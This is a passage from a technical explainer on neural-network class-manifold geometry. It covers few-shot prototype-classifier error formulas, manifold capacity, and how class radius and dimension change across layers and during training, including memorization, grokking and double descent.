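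$D_a$ is the participation ratio of class $a$. It enters because the average of $(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{e}_a)^2$ is the sum of the squared eigenvalues divided by $m$, which equals $R_a^4/(mD_a)$. The other three quantities are overlaps:

$$O_a=\frac{\boldsymbol\Delta^{\top}C_a\boldsymbol\Delta}{R_a^4},\qquad O_b=\frac{\boldsymbol\Delta^{\top}C_b\boldsymbol\Delta}{R_a^4},\qquad O_{ab}=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(C_aC_b)}{R_a^4}.$$

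$O_a$ and $O_b$ are the signal-noise overlaps, and $O_{ab}$ is the noise-noise overlap. The signal is $S=\|\boldsymbol\Delta\|^2/R_a^2$. Dividing the mean of $h$ by its standard deviation gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{SNR}_a=\frac{\tfrac12\left[S+\left(R_b^2/R_a^2-1\right)/m\right]}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{mD_a}+\dfrac{O_b}{m}+\dfrac{O_{ab}}{m}+O_a}}.$$

If $h$ is roughly normal, the error on class $a$ is $H(\mathrm{SNR}_a)$, where $H(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. An SNR of 0 gives an error rate of 50%, 1 gives 16%, 2 gives 2.3% and 3 gives 0.1%.

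*Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2025) uses this version. Sorscher and colleagues give a shorter one without $O_{ab}$, and some of their definitions average the squared radius over the features instead of summing it. Mixing averages with sums changes the signal by a factor equal to the number of features.

With more than two classes, the classifier makes a mistake if any wrong prototype is nearer than the right one, so its error is at most the sum of the pairwise errors.

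### A worked example

Suppose two classes have equal radii, a signal of 0.5 and no overlap of any kind. The formula reduces to $\mathrm{SNR}=0.25\sqrt{mD}$. With one example per class, the ResNet-50 estimate of $D=35$ gives an SNR of 1.48 and an error of 7%, while the macaque estimate of $D=12$ gives 0.87 and 19%. (This isolates the effect of dimension. It doesn't compare the network with the monkey, whose signals and overlaps also differ.)

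If both signal-noise overlaps are 0.01, then with $D=35$ and five examples the variance under the square root is $0.0057+0.002+0.01=0.0177$. The SNR is 1.88 and the error is 3%. More examples shrink the first two terms but not the third, so the SNR cannot exceed $0.25/0.1=2.5$ and the error cannot fall below 0.6%.

| Examples per class | $D=12$, no overlap | $D=35$, no overlap | $D=12$, overlap 0.01 | $D=35$, overlap 0.01 |
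|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 7.0% | 22% | 13% |
| 2 | 11% | 1.8% | 15% | 7.2% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 0.05% | 7.0% | 3.0% |
| 20 | 0.005% | Almost 0 | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| 100 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 0.6% | 0.6% |

$O_a$ equals the signal times the fraction of the class's variance that lies along the line between the centers, so an overlap of 0.01 here means that fraction is only 2%. The largest eigenvalue can hold up to $1/\sqrt{D_a}$ of the variance, so the overlap can be as large as $S/\sqrt{D_a}$, not $1/D_a$ as Li and colleagues write. For example, the earlier class with one eigenvalue of 10 and a hundred of 0.1 has a dimension of about 4 but half of its variance along one axis. If the other center lies in that direction and the signal is 1, the overlap is 0.5, twice the limit they state.

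### Unequal radii

The term $(R_b^2/R_a^2-1)/m$ biases classification against the more spread-out class. A test point from class $a$ has an average squared distance of $R_a^2+R_a^2/m$ to its own prototype and $\|\boldsymbol\Delta\|^2+R_a^2+R_b^2/m$ to the other. Examples from a widely spread class lie far from its center, so its prototype tends to be far from everything, including new members of the class.

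With $R_a^2=2$, $R_b^2=1$, $\|\boldsymbol\Delta\|^2=1$ and one example per class, both averages equal 4. The classifier then performs at chance on class $a$, and would do worse if $R_a$ were any larger. If the dimension is 35 and there is no overlap, it makes almost no mistakes on class $b$, and using five examples per class reduces the error on class $a$ to 0.4%.

Sorscher and colleagues found the same asymmetry in other few-shot classifiers, including maximum-margin ones. They attribute it to the difficulty of estimating a class's variability from a few examples. One example gives no information about spread. The prototype rule doesn't adjust for differences in radius, but with two or more examples per class, a classifier could estimate each radius and move its boundary to compensate.

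### What the formula leaves out

The noise-noise overlap is negligible when the two classes vary in different directions. But if they have the same covariance matrix, $O_{ab}$ equals $1/D_a$, which doubles the noise from limited dimension. In the example with $D=35$ and one image per class, the error rises from 7% to 15%. Shared axes therefore make few-shot learning harder, though they make random dichotomies easier to separate. A prototype classifier can't make its readout orthogonal to the shared directions, because the errors in its prototypes determine the tilt of its boundary.

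Both versions of the formula also omit the variance of $\tfrac12(\|\mathbf{e}_b\|^2-\|\mathbf{e}_a\|^2)$, which shrinks as $1/m^2$. With one example, this variance is zero if all the points of a class lie at the same distance from its center, but for two normally distributed classes of equal dimension it adds another $1/D$ to the noise variance. A pair of such classes with the same covariance therefore has three times the noise variance given by the short formula, and a one-shot error of 20% instead of 7%. By five examples, the $1/m^2$ part is a minor correction.

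The SNR depends only on each cloud's center and covariance matrix. Li and colleagues explain that these are enough for few-shot learning but not for capacity, because the prototypes fix the boundary and are plain averages that contain no information about the outermost points of a class. The ball, cube and cross with the same covariance in 20 dimensions therefore have the same SNR, despite their different capacities.

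But they need not have the same error. With one example from the 40-point cross, the product $\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{e}_a$ is zero unless the test point and the example lie on the same axis. It is large and negative only if they lie at opposite ends, which happens one time in 40. The actual error is 2.5% at signals of both 0.5 and 1.9, but the formula predicts 13% at 0.5 and 0.001% at 1.9. Rare, large deviations make the formula overestimate the error when classes are close together and underestimate it when they are far apart. The formula is much more accurate for high-dimensional clouds without such spikes, because $h$ is then a sum of many small contributions. Sorscher and colleagues found that it closely matched the actual error on synthetic ellipsoids and on real classes.

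### Why dimension has opposite effects

A single set of classes can show both effects. Suppose each class covers the surface of a sphere of radius 2 in $D$ dimensions, with random centers at distance 1 from the origin. The centers are about $\sqrt2$ apart, so the signal is $2/4=0.5$. In a layer with 1,000 features, raising $D$ from 12 to 35 lowers the number of classes that a hyperplane can separate in a random dichotomy from about 102 to 35. The same change lowers the one-shot error from about 20% to 8%. (These errors are slightly higher than in the worked example because randomly oriented classes overlap a little.)

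Capacity depends on the worst point of each class. Its score is $R\sqrt D$ below the center's, in units of the standard deviation of the centers' scores. With $R \approx 2$, this gap is 6.9 for $D=12$ and 11.8 for $D=35$. A typical point's score differs from the center's by only about $R$ in the same units, whatever the dimension.

In few-shot learning, the part of the weight vector that varies with class $a$ is the prototype error $\mathbf{e}_a$. Its typical length is $R/\sqrt m$, whatever the dimension. The noise is the inner product of two independent variations, one in the test point and one in the examples. Random directions become more nearly perpendicular as the dimension grows, so for a typical test point this product is about $R^2/\sqrt{mD}$, and its variance falls as $1/D$.

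Higher dimension does not help the worst point, which lies exactly opposite $\mathbf{e}_a$, where the product is $-R^2/\sqrt m$ in any dimension. With one example and a signal of 0.5, this is four times the average value of $h$ in magnitude, so the boundary cuts through the class at both $D=12$ and $D=35$. The worst point is typically on the correct side only with more than 16 examples. Higher dimension does not move the misclassified points, but it reduces the fraction of the class they make up, which is the error rate.

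The two results therefore differ in which points they count and in where the readout comes from. Cohen and Sompolinsky's readout, trained on exact class centers, falls between them. Its error doesn't depend on dimension and is measured over typical points, but it includes no error from estimating the centers from examples.

### When the benefit of dimension fades

Averaging more examples reduces the same noise that high dimension reduces, so more examples can partly substitute for higher dimension, and vice versa. Without overlap, only the product $mD$ matters, and tripling the dimension has the same effect as tripling the number of examples.

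With overlap, higher dimension stops helping after fewer examples. The noise from limited dimension, $1/(mD)$, falls below the test point's signal-noise overlap $O_a$ once $m$ exceeds $1/(D\,O_a)$. For an overlap of 0.01, this happens after about three examples at $D=35$ and eight at $D=12$. At 100 examples, the errors in the table above are 0.7% and 0.8%, so the higher dimension makes almost no difference.

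The benefit also assumes that the total variance stays the same and spreads over more directions. If each new direction adds variance, the radius grows and the signal falls. For example, if $D=12$ and the signal is 0.5, adding 23 directions, each with the same variance as each of the first 12, reduces the signal to 0.17. The one-shot error then rises from 19% to 31%, although the dimension has nearly tripled. Signal and dimension do tend to move in opposite directions in real data. St-Yves and colleagues found a correlation of −0.86 between their averages across areas of the human visual cortex and layers of artificial networks. A rise in dimension from one layer to the next therefore isn't enough to predict easier few-shot learning.

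Finally, the classifier must read enough features to take advantage of the dimension. If it reads only $M$ features chosen at random, Sorscher and colleagues derive

$$\mathrm{SNR}(M)=\frac{\mathrm{SNR}_\infty}{\sqrt{1+D/M}},$$

where $\mathrm{SNR}_\infty$ is the value with unlimited features and $D$ is the true dimension. For $D=35$ without overlap, 200 features give a one-shot error of 8.6% instead of 7%, while 35 features give 15%.

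### Many examples and d-prime

As $m$ grows without limit, all that remains is

$$\mathrm{SNR}_a\to\frac{S}{2\sqrt{O_a}}=\frac{\|\boldsymbol\Delta\|}{2\sigma_a},$$

where $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of class $a$ along the line between the centers. (The limit printed by Sorscher and colleagues lacks the square root.) The overall radius and the dimension have disappeared, except through their effect on $\sigma_a$.

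The ratio $\|\boldsymbol\Delta\|/\sigma_a$ is d-prime ($d'$) from signal detection theory, which measures how many standard deviations separate two distributions on a line. The SNR is half of $d'$ because the boundary lies midway between the centers. In the worked example with overlap, $d'$ is 5. *A Statistical Model for Predicting Generalization in Few-Shot Classification* (2022) gives the corresponding formula for round normal clouds, where $\sigma_a$ is the same in every direction.

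In *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026) tested how much of the many-example error comes from overlap. They classified images into the 1,000 ImageNet classes with 85.5% accuracy, using DINOv3, an image model with 7 billion parameters, and a close variant of the prototype rule. They then rotated each cloud at random around its own center, which preserves its radius, its dimension and the distances between centers but destroys any special alignment with the lines between centers. Accuracy rose to 100%. The classes were thus small enough to tell apart almost perfectly, and the errors came from variation that pointed toward other classes.

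The normal approximation overestimated accuracy in every model that Avidan and colleagues checked, because the variation along these lines has heavy tails. To match the observed accuracy, they had to multiply the radius in their theory by 1.32 for DINOv3 and by 1.12 for the language model Qwen3-32B. Across 36 models, this multiplier had a correlation of 0.90 with a direct measure of how heavy the tails were.

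Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, avoid the normal assumption altogether. When the centers are known exactly, they show that the error on class $a$ is at most

$$\frac{4}{4+d'^2}$$

for a distribution of any shape. No smaller bound is possible from the variance alone. For $d'=5$, the bound is 14%, compared with 0.6% for a normal distribution, so tails could in principle raise the error more than twentyfold.

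Luthra and colleagues' bound for a finite number of examples adds corrections that depend on total variance but not on dimension, so it misses the noise reduction that high dimension brings. For the worked example with 100 images per class, the bound on the error exceeds 100%, while the SNR formula predicts an error of less than 1%. The bound was informative for real encoders at moderate numbers of examples, but it can't be used to judge whether higher dimension would help.

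### Fisher's discriminant

A prototype classifier always points its weight vector along the line between the prototypes. When the classes vary a lot along that line, another direction may separate them better. In 1936, the statistician Ronald Fisher proposed choosing the weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ that maximizes the squared distance between the projected centers relative to the variance within the classes:

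$$\frac{(\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol\Delta)^2}{\mathbf{w}^{\top}C\mathbf{w}},$$

where $C$ is the average of the two covariance matrices. This ratio is the square of $d'$ measured along $\mathbf{w}$. If $C$ is invertible, the maximum is at $\mathbf{w}=C^{-1}\boldsymbol\Delta$, which gives little weight to directions with high variance. For normal classes with equal covariance, no classifier of any kind does better on average, and the two errors with known centers are

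$$\varepsilon_{\text{prototype}}=H\!\left(\frac{\|\boldsymbol\Delta\|^2}{2\sqrt{\boldsymbol\Delta^{\top}C\boldsymbol\Delta}}\right),\qquad \varepsilon_{\text{Fisher}}=H\!\left(\tfrac12\sqrt{\boldsymbol\Delta^{\top}C^{-1}\boldsymbol\Delta}\right).$$

In one example, two classes in a plane each have variance 9 horizontally and 1 vertically, and their centers differ by 4 in both directions. The prototype classifier weights the two coordinates equally, has a $d'$ of 2.5 and misclassifies 10% of points. Fisher's discriminant gives the vertical coordinate nine times the weight of the horizontal one, has a $d'$ of 4.2 and misclassifies 1.8%. If the vertical variance shrinks to zero, the classes become parallel lines that a horizontal boundary separates perfectly, but the prototype classifier still misclassifies 9% of points, even with unlimited examples. The two classifiers are the same only when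 the line between the centers is parallel to one of the axes of the clouds, which is always true for round clouds.

The prototype rule is linear, so the best linear classifier can't do worse. But finding the best one takes data. In a layer with 2,048 features, the covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, far more than a few images can determine.

A maximum-margin classifier also accounts for the variation around the centers, without estimating a covariance matrix. With one example per class, its boundary is identical to the prototype classifier's. With a few more, the two boundaries remain close in high dimensions because the examples are nearly perpendicular and the maximum-margin solution weights them almost equally. On ResNet-50 features, Sorscher and colleagues found that the two classifiers had about the same accuracy up to roughly eight examples per class, and that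 the maximum-margin classifier was better beyond that.

They also tested a nearest-neighbor rule, which compares a new image with every stored example instead of with averages. The number of examples it needed to outperform the prototype rule grew exponentially with dimension, roughly as $e^{D/10}$, or about 3 examples at $D=12$ and 33 at $D=35$. Averaging therefore helps most when classes are high-dimensional and examples are few.

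### Information from outside the examples

If new classes vary in much the same way as familiar ones, a classifier can use the familiar classes' covariance for the new ones. *Knowledge Fermentation* (2026) estimates a shared covariance from other classes and applies a linear map that shrinks the directions with the most within-class variation. If the classes are normally distributed with a common covariance and the map makes that covariance spherical, choosing the nearest prototype in the new space is equivalent to using Fisher's discriminant.

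The map doesn't remove the errors in the prototypes, and it can amplify them by stretching directions that had little variance. Even if it made the classes perfectly round in 2,048 dimensions, with one example each they would need a $d'$ of almost 13 to reduce the error to 16%. With known centers, the error at that distance would be practically zero. *Knowledge Fermentation* deals with part of this problem by rescaling the features after the map, since prototypes from few examples have unreliable lengths. It also weakens the map when tests on held-out classes indicate that the map removes information about class identity.

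A prototype can also come from a different source entirely. Sorscher and colleagues took word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to words, for the names of the 1,000 classes that ResNet-50 was trained on. They found the rotation, shift and scaling that best matched these vectors to the image centers. Applying the same map to the names of new classes gave prototypes without any images. For fixed prototypes $\mathbf{y}_a$ and $\mathbf{y}_b$, the derivation above gives

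$$\mathrm{SNR}_a=\frac{\|\mathbf{c}_a-\mathbf{y}_b\|^2-\|\mathbf{c}_a-\mathbf{y}_a\|^2}{2\sqrt{(\mathbf{y}_a-\mathbf{y}_b)^{\top}C_a(\mathbf{y}_a-\mathbf{y}_b)}}.$$

On pairs of new classes, classification with name-based prototypes was 93.4% accurate, slightly better than with prototypes from a single image (92.0%). The name-based prototypes were usually farther from the true centers, which lowers the numerator of the signal-to-noise ratio. But the images varied less along the lines joining the name-based prototypes, which reduced the denominator enough to raise the ratio overall. With two or more images per class, averaging reduced the noise enough for the image-based prototypes to do better.

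## How class geometry changes across layers and during training

Classes shrink, vary in fewer directions and become less bunched together from the pixels to the feature layer of a trained image classifier. Cohen and colleagues found this in AlexNet, the deeper VGG-16 and ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet. They took 50 classes at a time, sampled 4,096 features from each layer, and computed capacity, effective radius and effective dimension from anchor points. They did this once with all of the roughly 1,000 photographs in each class, and once with only the 10% to which a trained AlexNet gave the highest scores for the correct class.

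In AlexNet, the effective dimension of the smaller clouds fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the feature layer. The effective radius, divided by the center's distance from the origin, fell from above 1.4 in the pixels to 0.8. Capacity rose a little in the early layers and much more in the last few. VGG-16 showed a similar pattern but reached a higher capacity, which fits its higher accuracy on ImageNet.

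Two controls show that the change across layers depends on training and on real classes. In an AlexNet with random weights, capacity and geometry hardly improved from layer to layer. When Cohen and colleagues kept the trained network but assigned the photographs to classes at random, the manifolds had the same radius and dimension in every layer. In the pixels, real classes had a radius and dimension similar to those of the random ones, so a linear classifier working on pixels can separate real classes little better than random groups of photographs.

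The random case also explains the starting values. For a cloud of $M$ random points, theory gives an effective radius of $\sqrt{\pi-1}$, or about 1.46, an effective dimension of about $0.73M$ and a capacity of $2/M$. A hundred photographs would therefore have a dimension of about 73 whatever they showed, and a thousand about 730, so the starting dimension of 80 reflects the number of photographs more than their content.

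To allow for this, Cohen and colleagues divided each capacity by its value for random points. The ratio rose from about 1 in the pixels to about 10 in the last layers, and it rose more for the full classes than for the smaller clouds. The rise therefore can't be due only to choosing the smaller clouds' photographs by AlexNet's own scores, which favors photographs that its last layers already place close together. A remaining limitation is that the measurements used images the networks had trained on, because only ImageNet's training set has about 1,000 photographs per class.

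### How much the smaller radius and dimension are worth

The ball formula converts the AlexNet values into numbers of separable classes. For 1,000 features it gives:

| Effective radius | Effective dimension | Classes | Relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 80 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 31 | 1.7 |
| 1.4 | 20 | 74 | 3.9 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 119 | 6.3 |

The lower dimension accounts for much more of the gain than the smaller radius. Cohen and colleagues reached the same conclusion by replacing each cloud with a ball that had the measured dimension but kept the radius from the pixels. These balls had 90% of the full capacity in early layers and 55% in the last ones. The corresponding figure in the table is 74 out of 119, or 62%. Capacity rose only a little for balls with the measured radius but the dimension from the pixels.

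In AlexNet, dimension fell by 75% and radius by only 43%, so the drop in dimension did more to raise capacity. When the radius is near 1, cutting either one by a tenth raises capacity by roughly a tenth.

The class centers are correlated, although the table treats them as uncorrelated. The average absolute cosine between centers fell across the layers of the trained AlexNet but not the untrained one, and this fall also raises capacity. Replacing the centers with random ones raised capacity most in the first layers, where the original centers were most correlated. Cohen and colleagues computed the radius after projecting out the directions that the centers share. This shortens the centers and so increases the radius, which is measured relative to their length. A fall in center correlation may therefore appear partly as a fall in radius. The axes of different classes were also less aligned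 in deeper layers, but this had little effect on capacity.

Networks reduce some kinds of variation much earlier than others. For manifolds made by shifting a single image, the effective dimension dropped sharply at the first layer. The radius fell there and again in the final layers, with little change in between. For manifolds made from different photographs of the same class, the radius fell roughly linearly across the layers. The first layer can remove much of the variation caused by a shift in position, but reducing the differences between one dog and another takes the whole network. With the strongest distortions, the capacity for single-image manifolds rose almost a hundredfold between the pixels and the feature layer.

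### What the individual operations do

Dimension falls unevenly across layers. Effective dimension and the participation ratio both rose in some intermediate layers, partly because some operations within a layer have opposing effects.

A convolution computes the same weighted sums at every position in an image, while a fully connected operation computes weighted sums of all the features. A ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Cohen and colleagues measured the clouds before and after each operation, and before and after common sequences of them:

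| Operation | Radius | Dimension | Center correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU alone | Usually falls | Usually rises | Usually falls |
| Max pooling alone | Falls | Falls | Usually rises |
| Convolution and ReLU, once or more, then pooling | Tends to fall | Tends to fall | Falls |
| Fully connected, then ReLU | Falls | Falls | May rise |

A ReLU can shrink a class and raise its dimension at the same time. For example, if a class consists of points spread evenly along the segment from $(-1,1)$ to $(1,-1)$, the ReLU bends the segment into an L that runs from $(0,1)$ through the origin to $(1,0)$. The root-mean-square radius falls from 0.82 to 0.46, but the participation ratio rises from 1 to 1.47 because the points no longer lie on a single straight line.

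Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, found a similar effect with estimators of intrinsic dimension. They estimated the dimension of each class separately in two image classifiers and found that ReLUs increased the estimates by an average factor of 1.16, with an uncertainty of 0.19. As in the example, true intrinsic dimension can't rise at a ReLU, so the increase probably reflects the bending. Most of the reduction in estimated dimension happened in the weighted sums before the ReLU.

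Pooling discards details of position, which shrinks each class. It also seems to remove some of what distinguishes the classes, since their centers become more alike. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to spatial averaging.

Convolutions and fully connected operations had no consistent effect on their own. Trained weights make the opposing effects add up to a net improvement, which is why a random network with the same operations improves so little. In ResNet-50, each block between two skip connections (shortcuts that carry activations past several layers) lowered the radius, dimension and correlations together.

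### Speech and language

Stephenson and colleagues found the same pattern in speech, using recordings held out from training. They studied one network that identified words in two-second clips and another, Deep Speech 2, that transcribed speech into characters. In both, each word's cloud of activations, formed from recordings of different speakers, became more separable from the others in later layers as the clouds' radius, dimension and center correlations fell. With random initial weights, the center correlations instead rose from layer to layer.

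Which classes become separable depends on the training task. When Stephenson and colleagues trained the first network to identify speakers instead, it did not make words more separable. Networks trained on words or transcription lost the separation between speakers. Deep Speech 2 was trained without word labels, yet in its final layers words were far more separable than phonemes, the individual speech sounds.

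In language models, depth can also make classes larger. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (Mamou, Le and colleagues, 2020) studied BERT, a 12-layer model trained to fill in hidden words, and four similar models. The classes included the 80 most frequent words in a collection of texts and 33 parts of speech, each with 50 occurrences in different sentences. When the word was hidden, these classes became more separable with depth, and their radius, dimension and center correlations fell. When the word was left visible, the classes became less separable with depth, and all three measures rose.

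The reversal makes sense given how each cloud starts. A visible word enters the network as nearly the same vector every time, so its cloud starts as almost a point, and each layer then mixes in more of the surrounding sentence. A hidden word enters as a blank, and the model has to infer the likely word from context. Mamou and colleagues also reversed the trend for visible words by further training BERT to label parts of speech, after which the words' parts of speech became more separable with depth.

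In the same experiments, two measures of difficulty disagreed. For visible words, the capacity for parts of speech fell across BERT's layers. But a linear classifier trained on 80% of the data recognized more of each class in later layers, while one trained on only 10% recognized less. Mamou and colleagues explain that the layers separate the different uses of each word, such as "run" as a noun and as a verb, even as the clouds for whole parts of speech grow. A classifier with many examples can use those local separations. Consistent with this, capacity rose, most strongly in the middle layers, when they used only words that can be at least three parts of speech.

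Few comparable measurements exist for large language models. Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Prompting*, use capacity to compare ways of prompting models without instruction training. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) measures capacity at successive moments of a model's reasoning and calls the use of the theory on such models nascent. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) measures intrinsic dimension, which peaked 40% to 60% of the way through every model tested and fell to between 11 and 15 in the final layers. This fall resembles the late compression in image networks, but the measurement treats each layer's activations as one manifold, so it doesn't show whether individual classes shrink.

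### Why training compresses classes

During training, the capacity of Stephenson and colleagues' word-recognition network rose, while the radius, dimension and center correlations of its word clouds fell. The participation ratio of all the activations together also rose, so the words as a group spread over more directions even though each word varied in fewer. In Recanatesi and colleagues' image classifiers, training slightly raised the local intrinsic dimension of single classes in early layers and clearly lowered it in the final ones.

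They also offer a reason for the compression. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, updates the weights from a small batch of examples at a time, so every update contains some noise. Recanatesi and colleagues represent this noise as independent random errors $\Xi$, with variance $\sigma^2$, in the readout weights $W$. Let $\mathbf{h}$ be an activation vector and $\mathbf{y}$ the desired output, with one entry for each of $c$ classes. Averaged over the noise, the squared error is

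$$\big\langle\|\mathbf{y}-(W+\Xi)\mathbf{h}\|^2\big\rangle=\|\mathbf{y}-W\mathbf{h}\|^2+c\,\sigma^2\|\mathbf{h}\|^2.$$

The last term penalizes every component of $\mathbf{h}$, but only the components that the readout uses can reduce the first term, so training removes the rest. If the earlier layers could produce any activation vector, the best choice would depend only on $\mathbf{y}$, and each class would shrink to a single point. Real networks are less flexible, and their training noise is correlated across weights, so the argument explains the direction of the change better than its size.

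### Memorizing wrong labels

Small, low-dimensional classes don't prove that a network has learned anything general. In *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues gave random labels to half of the training images in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained a VGG-16 on the full training set without regularization until it had memorized nearly all the labels. They then grouped the randomly labeled images by the label used in training and, separately, by the true label, and measured 100 clouds of 50 images each.

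When test accuracy peaked during training, the clouds based on true labels were more separable in deeper layers, even though the network was learning to give those images other labels. The clouds based on random labels had a capacity close to 0.04, the value for 50 random points.

By the end of training, the radius and dimension of the random-label clouds had dropped in the last few layers and their capacity had risen sharply, while the true-label clouds there had become harder to separate. The early layers had barely changed. Held-out images behaved like the true-label clouds throughout, so measuring them would have revealed the problem, whereas the training images grouped by their training labels kept looking better.

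To test whether the late layers were responsible, Stephenson and colleagues reset the weights of single layers in the final network to their values from earlier in training. Resetting only the last convolutional layer brought the network back to more than 90% of its best test accuracy, even with the three layers after it unchanged.

One explanation for why networks learn correctly labeled images before randomly labeled ones is how the examples combine in a weight update. Early in training, correctly labeled images of one class tend to activate the same features, so their contributions to the update add up. Images that share a random label have little in common, so their contributions mostly cancel. Weak updates in the early layers cannot explain the order, because those updates stayed large until well after memorization.

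The same study connects class dimension to double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as networks get larger. In ResNet-18 networks of different widths, trained on CIFAR-100 with 10% random labels, the effective dimension of the test classes also fell, rose and fell again. The radius and the center correlations moved in a single direction, so dimension was the only geometric measure that followed the same pattern as the test error.

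### Lazy and rich learning

Networks can also fit their training data in a lazy regime, where they learn mainly by adjusting the readout and their features barely change. In the rich regime, training reorganizes the features around the task. Chou and colleagues moved networks between the two regimes by changing how fast the hidden layers learn relative to the readout, then measured the clouds that test inputs form in the last layer. For VGG-11 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, richer training increased capacity more. In two-layer networks on synthetic data, capacity distinguished degrees of richness better than the size of the weight changes or the test accuracy did.

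The two-layer networks raised their capacity in different ways depending on how rich the training was. Moving from lazy to moderately rich training lowered both the radius and the dimension. Still richer training let the radius grow again but lowered the dimension further. The lower dimension can outweigh the larger radius. In the ball formula, going from a radius of 0.8 and a dimension of 20 to a radius of 1.2 and a dimension of 12 raises the limit for 1,000 features from 119 classes to 133. For a prototype classifier with one example per class, the larger radius and the lower dimension are both harmful, and without overlap they cut its signal-to-noise ratio to about a third.

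Networks with the same capacity can have different class geometry. Chou and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process their input over time, on simple decision tasks from neuroscience, and varied the rank of the initial connection weights. Networks that started with low rank also started with lower capacity. They caught up during training, but their class manifolds ended with a larger radius and a lower dimension than those of the other networks.

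For VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, the paper describes at least four stages of training, most of them after accuracy had leveled off. The classes first contract, then become more aligned with each other, then move apart, and finally settle as the alignment between their centers decreases further. The paper's plot of these stages rescales every measure to run from 0 to 1, so it shows the order of the changes but not their size.

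### Grokking and double descent

In grokking, a network gets nearly every training example right while its test accuracy stays near chance, then rises abruptly much later. One explanation is that training is lazy at first and becomes rich when test accuracy rises. If so, class geometry should hardly change before that rise.

*Two Speeds of Learning* tests this prediction by measuring the feature layer and the readout separately. The experiments used a simple fully connected network and a small transformer on each of three tasks: addition modulo 113, composition of two permutations of five objects, and sparse parity, in which the label depends on 3 of 40 binary inputs. For each checkpoint, the study computed $N_{\text{crit}}$, the number of features a readout needs to separate the classes.

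$N_{\text{crit}}$ began to fall well before test accuracy rose. Depending on the task and architecture, about 20% to 80% of its total fall on training examples came before that point, and about 5% to 50% on test examples. Features were therefore improving while test accuracy was still near chance, which rules out a strictly lazy start to training. The evidence that this improvement didn't speed up later is weaker, because half or more of the fall on test examples came after test accuracy began to rise, and these percentages don't account for how long each phase lasted.

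The readout was learning faster, in a direction that favored the training examples. The study measured how closely the similarities between activation vectors matched the labels, which indicates how quickly a readout could learn the labels from those vectors. Before test accuracy rose, the match was much closer for training examples than for test examples, and the gap then closed. The gap was much smaller in comparison runs with settings that prevented grokking.

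Radius and dimension fell in both architectures, but the relations between classes changed in opposite ways. In the fully connected networks, the centers became more aligned and the axes less so, while the transformers did the reverse. According to the theory of correlated classes, both changes in the fully connected networks make separation harder, so the smaller radius and dimension must have more than compensated. (The paper itself counts the lower axis alignment as an improvement.)

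An earlier report of grokking on handwritten digits turned out to describe a different phenomenon. The network was trained on only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images, starting from greatly enlarged weights. It ended at about 80% test accuracy, whereas a standard linear method with a suitable kernel reaches nearly 98% on the same task. Before test accuracy rose, $N_{\text{crit}}$ increased and linear-probe accuracy fell, so training was damaging the features. With normal initial weights and 10,000 images, both the delay in test accuracy and the damage to the features disappeared.

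Double descent can also occur within a single training run. *Two Speeds of Learning* reproduced it with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data, with up to 20% of the labels wrong. While test accuracy was falling, $N_{\text{crit}}$ rose and the accuracy of a linear probe trained on the correct labels stopped improving. The probe was still more accurate than the network's own readout, so the features held more information about the true classes than the readout used. When test accuracy later recovered, the features of wrongly labeled images matched their assigned labels more closely than the features of correctly labeled images did. With no wrong labels, neither the dip in test accuracy nor these other effects occurred.

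## Predicting which classes and pairs of classes are hard

A network with high average accuracy can still confuse particular classes. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) predicts the error for every pair of classes, and separately for test images from each class in the pair, so researchers can check its predictions pair by pair.

### Nearly a million pairs of new classes

Sorscher and colleagues did this with a ResNet-50 trained on 1,000 of the 21,840 classes in ImageNet21k, the full ImageNet collection. From the remaining classes, they kept specific ones such as "wildebeest", dropped broad ones such as "mammal" and abstract ones such as "green", and chose the 1,000 with the most images, taking 500 images of each. These 1,000 classes form 999,000 pairs, counting both directions.

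The prototype classifier's 98.6% accuracy with five examples per class depended on the trained features. It averaged 66% on raw pixels and 56% on untrained ResNet-50 features. The new classes had nearly the same geometry in the feature layer as the 1,000 training classes, with slightly lower signals and slightly higher overlaps.

For each pair of classes, Sorscher and colleagues estimated the centers, radii, dimensions and overlaps, calculated the SNR from them and converted it to a predicted error. They then measured the actual error of classifiers that learned from five examples per class. The predicted and measured errors agreed closely across pairs, including laughing gull against black-backed gull and pepperoni pizza against sausage pizza. The formula has no fitted constants, so the agreement can't come from tuning.

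Some agreement is expected, because the formula follows from the definition of the classifier. The formula could fail only because it omits some terms or because it assumes that the classifier's scores are roughly normal. Both can matter, as the 40-point cross showed. The test therefore shows that real classes in this layer are smooth and high-dimensional enough for the approximation to work.

The signal and the difference in radius varied much more from pair to pair than the noise terms did. Sorscher and colleagues could see the effects of dimension and overlap only by comparing pairs with nearly the same signal. Within this layer, a pair is therefore usually hard because its centers are close together relative to the spread of the classes, and dimension plays a smaller part.

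Mostly the same pairs of classes were hard for different networks, although the results for AlexNet and the VGG networks agreed less with the others. The pattern also held for SimCLR, which is trained without labels, and CLIP, which is trained on images paired with text.

### Lopsided errors

With one example each of two flowering plants, prairie gentian and plumbago, the classifier recognized 87% of the prairie gentian images but only 44% of the plumbago images, which is worse than guessing. From the 66% average alone, this would look like an ordinary hard pair.

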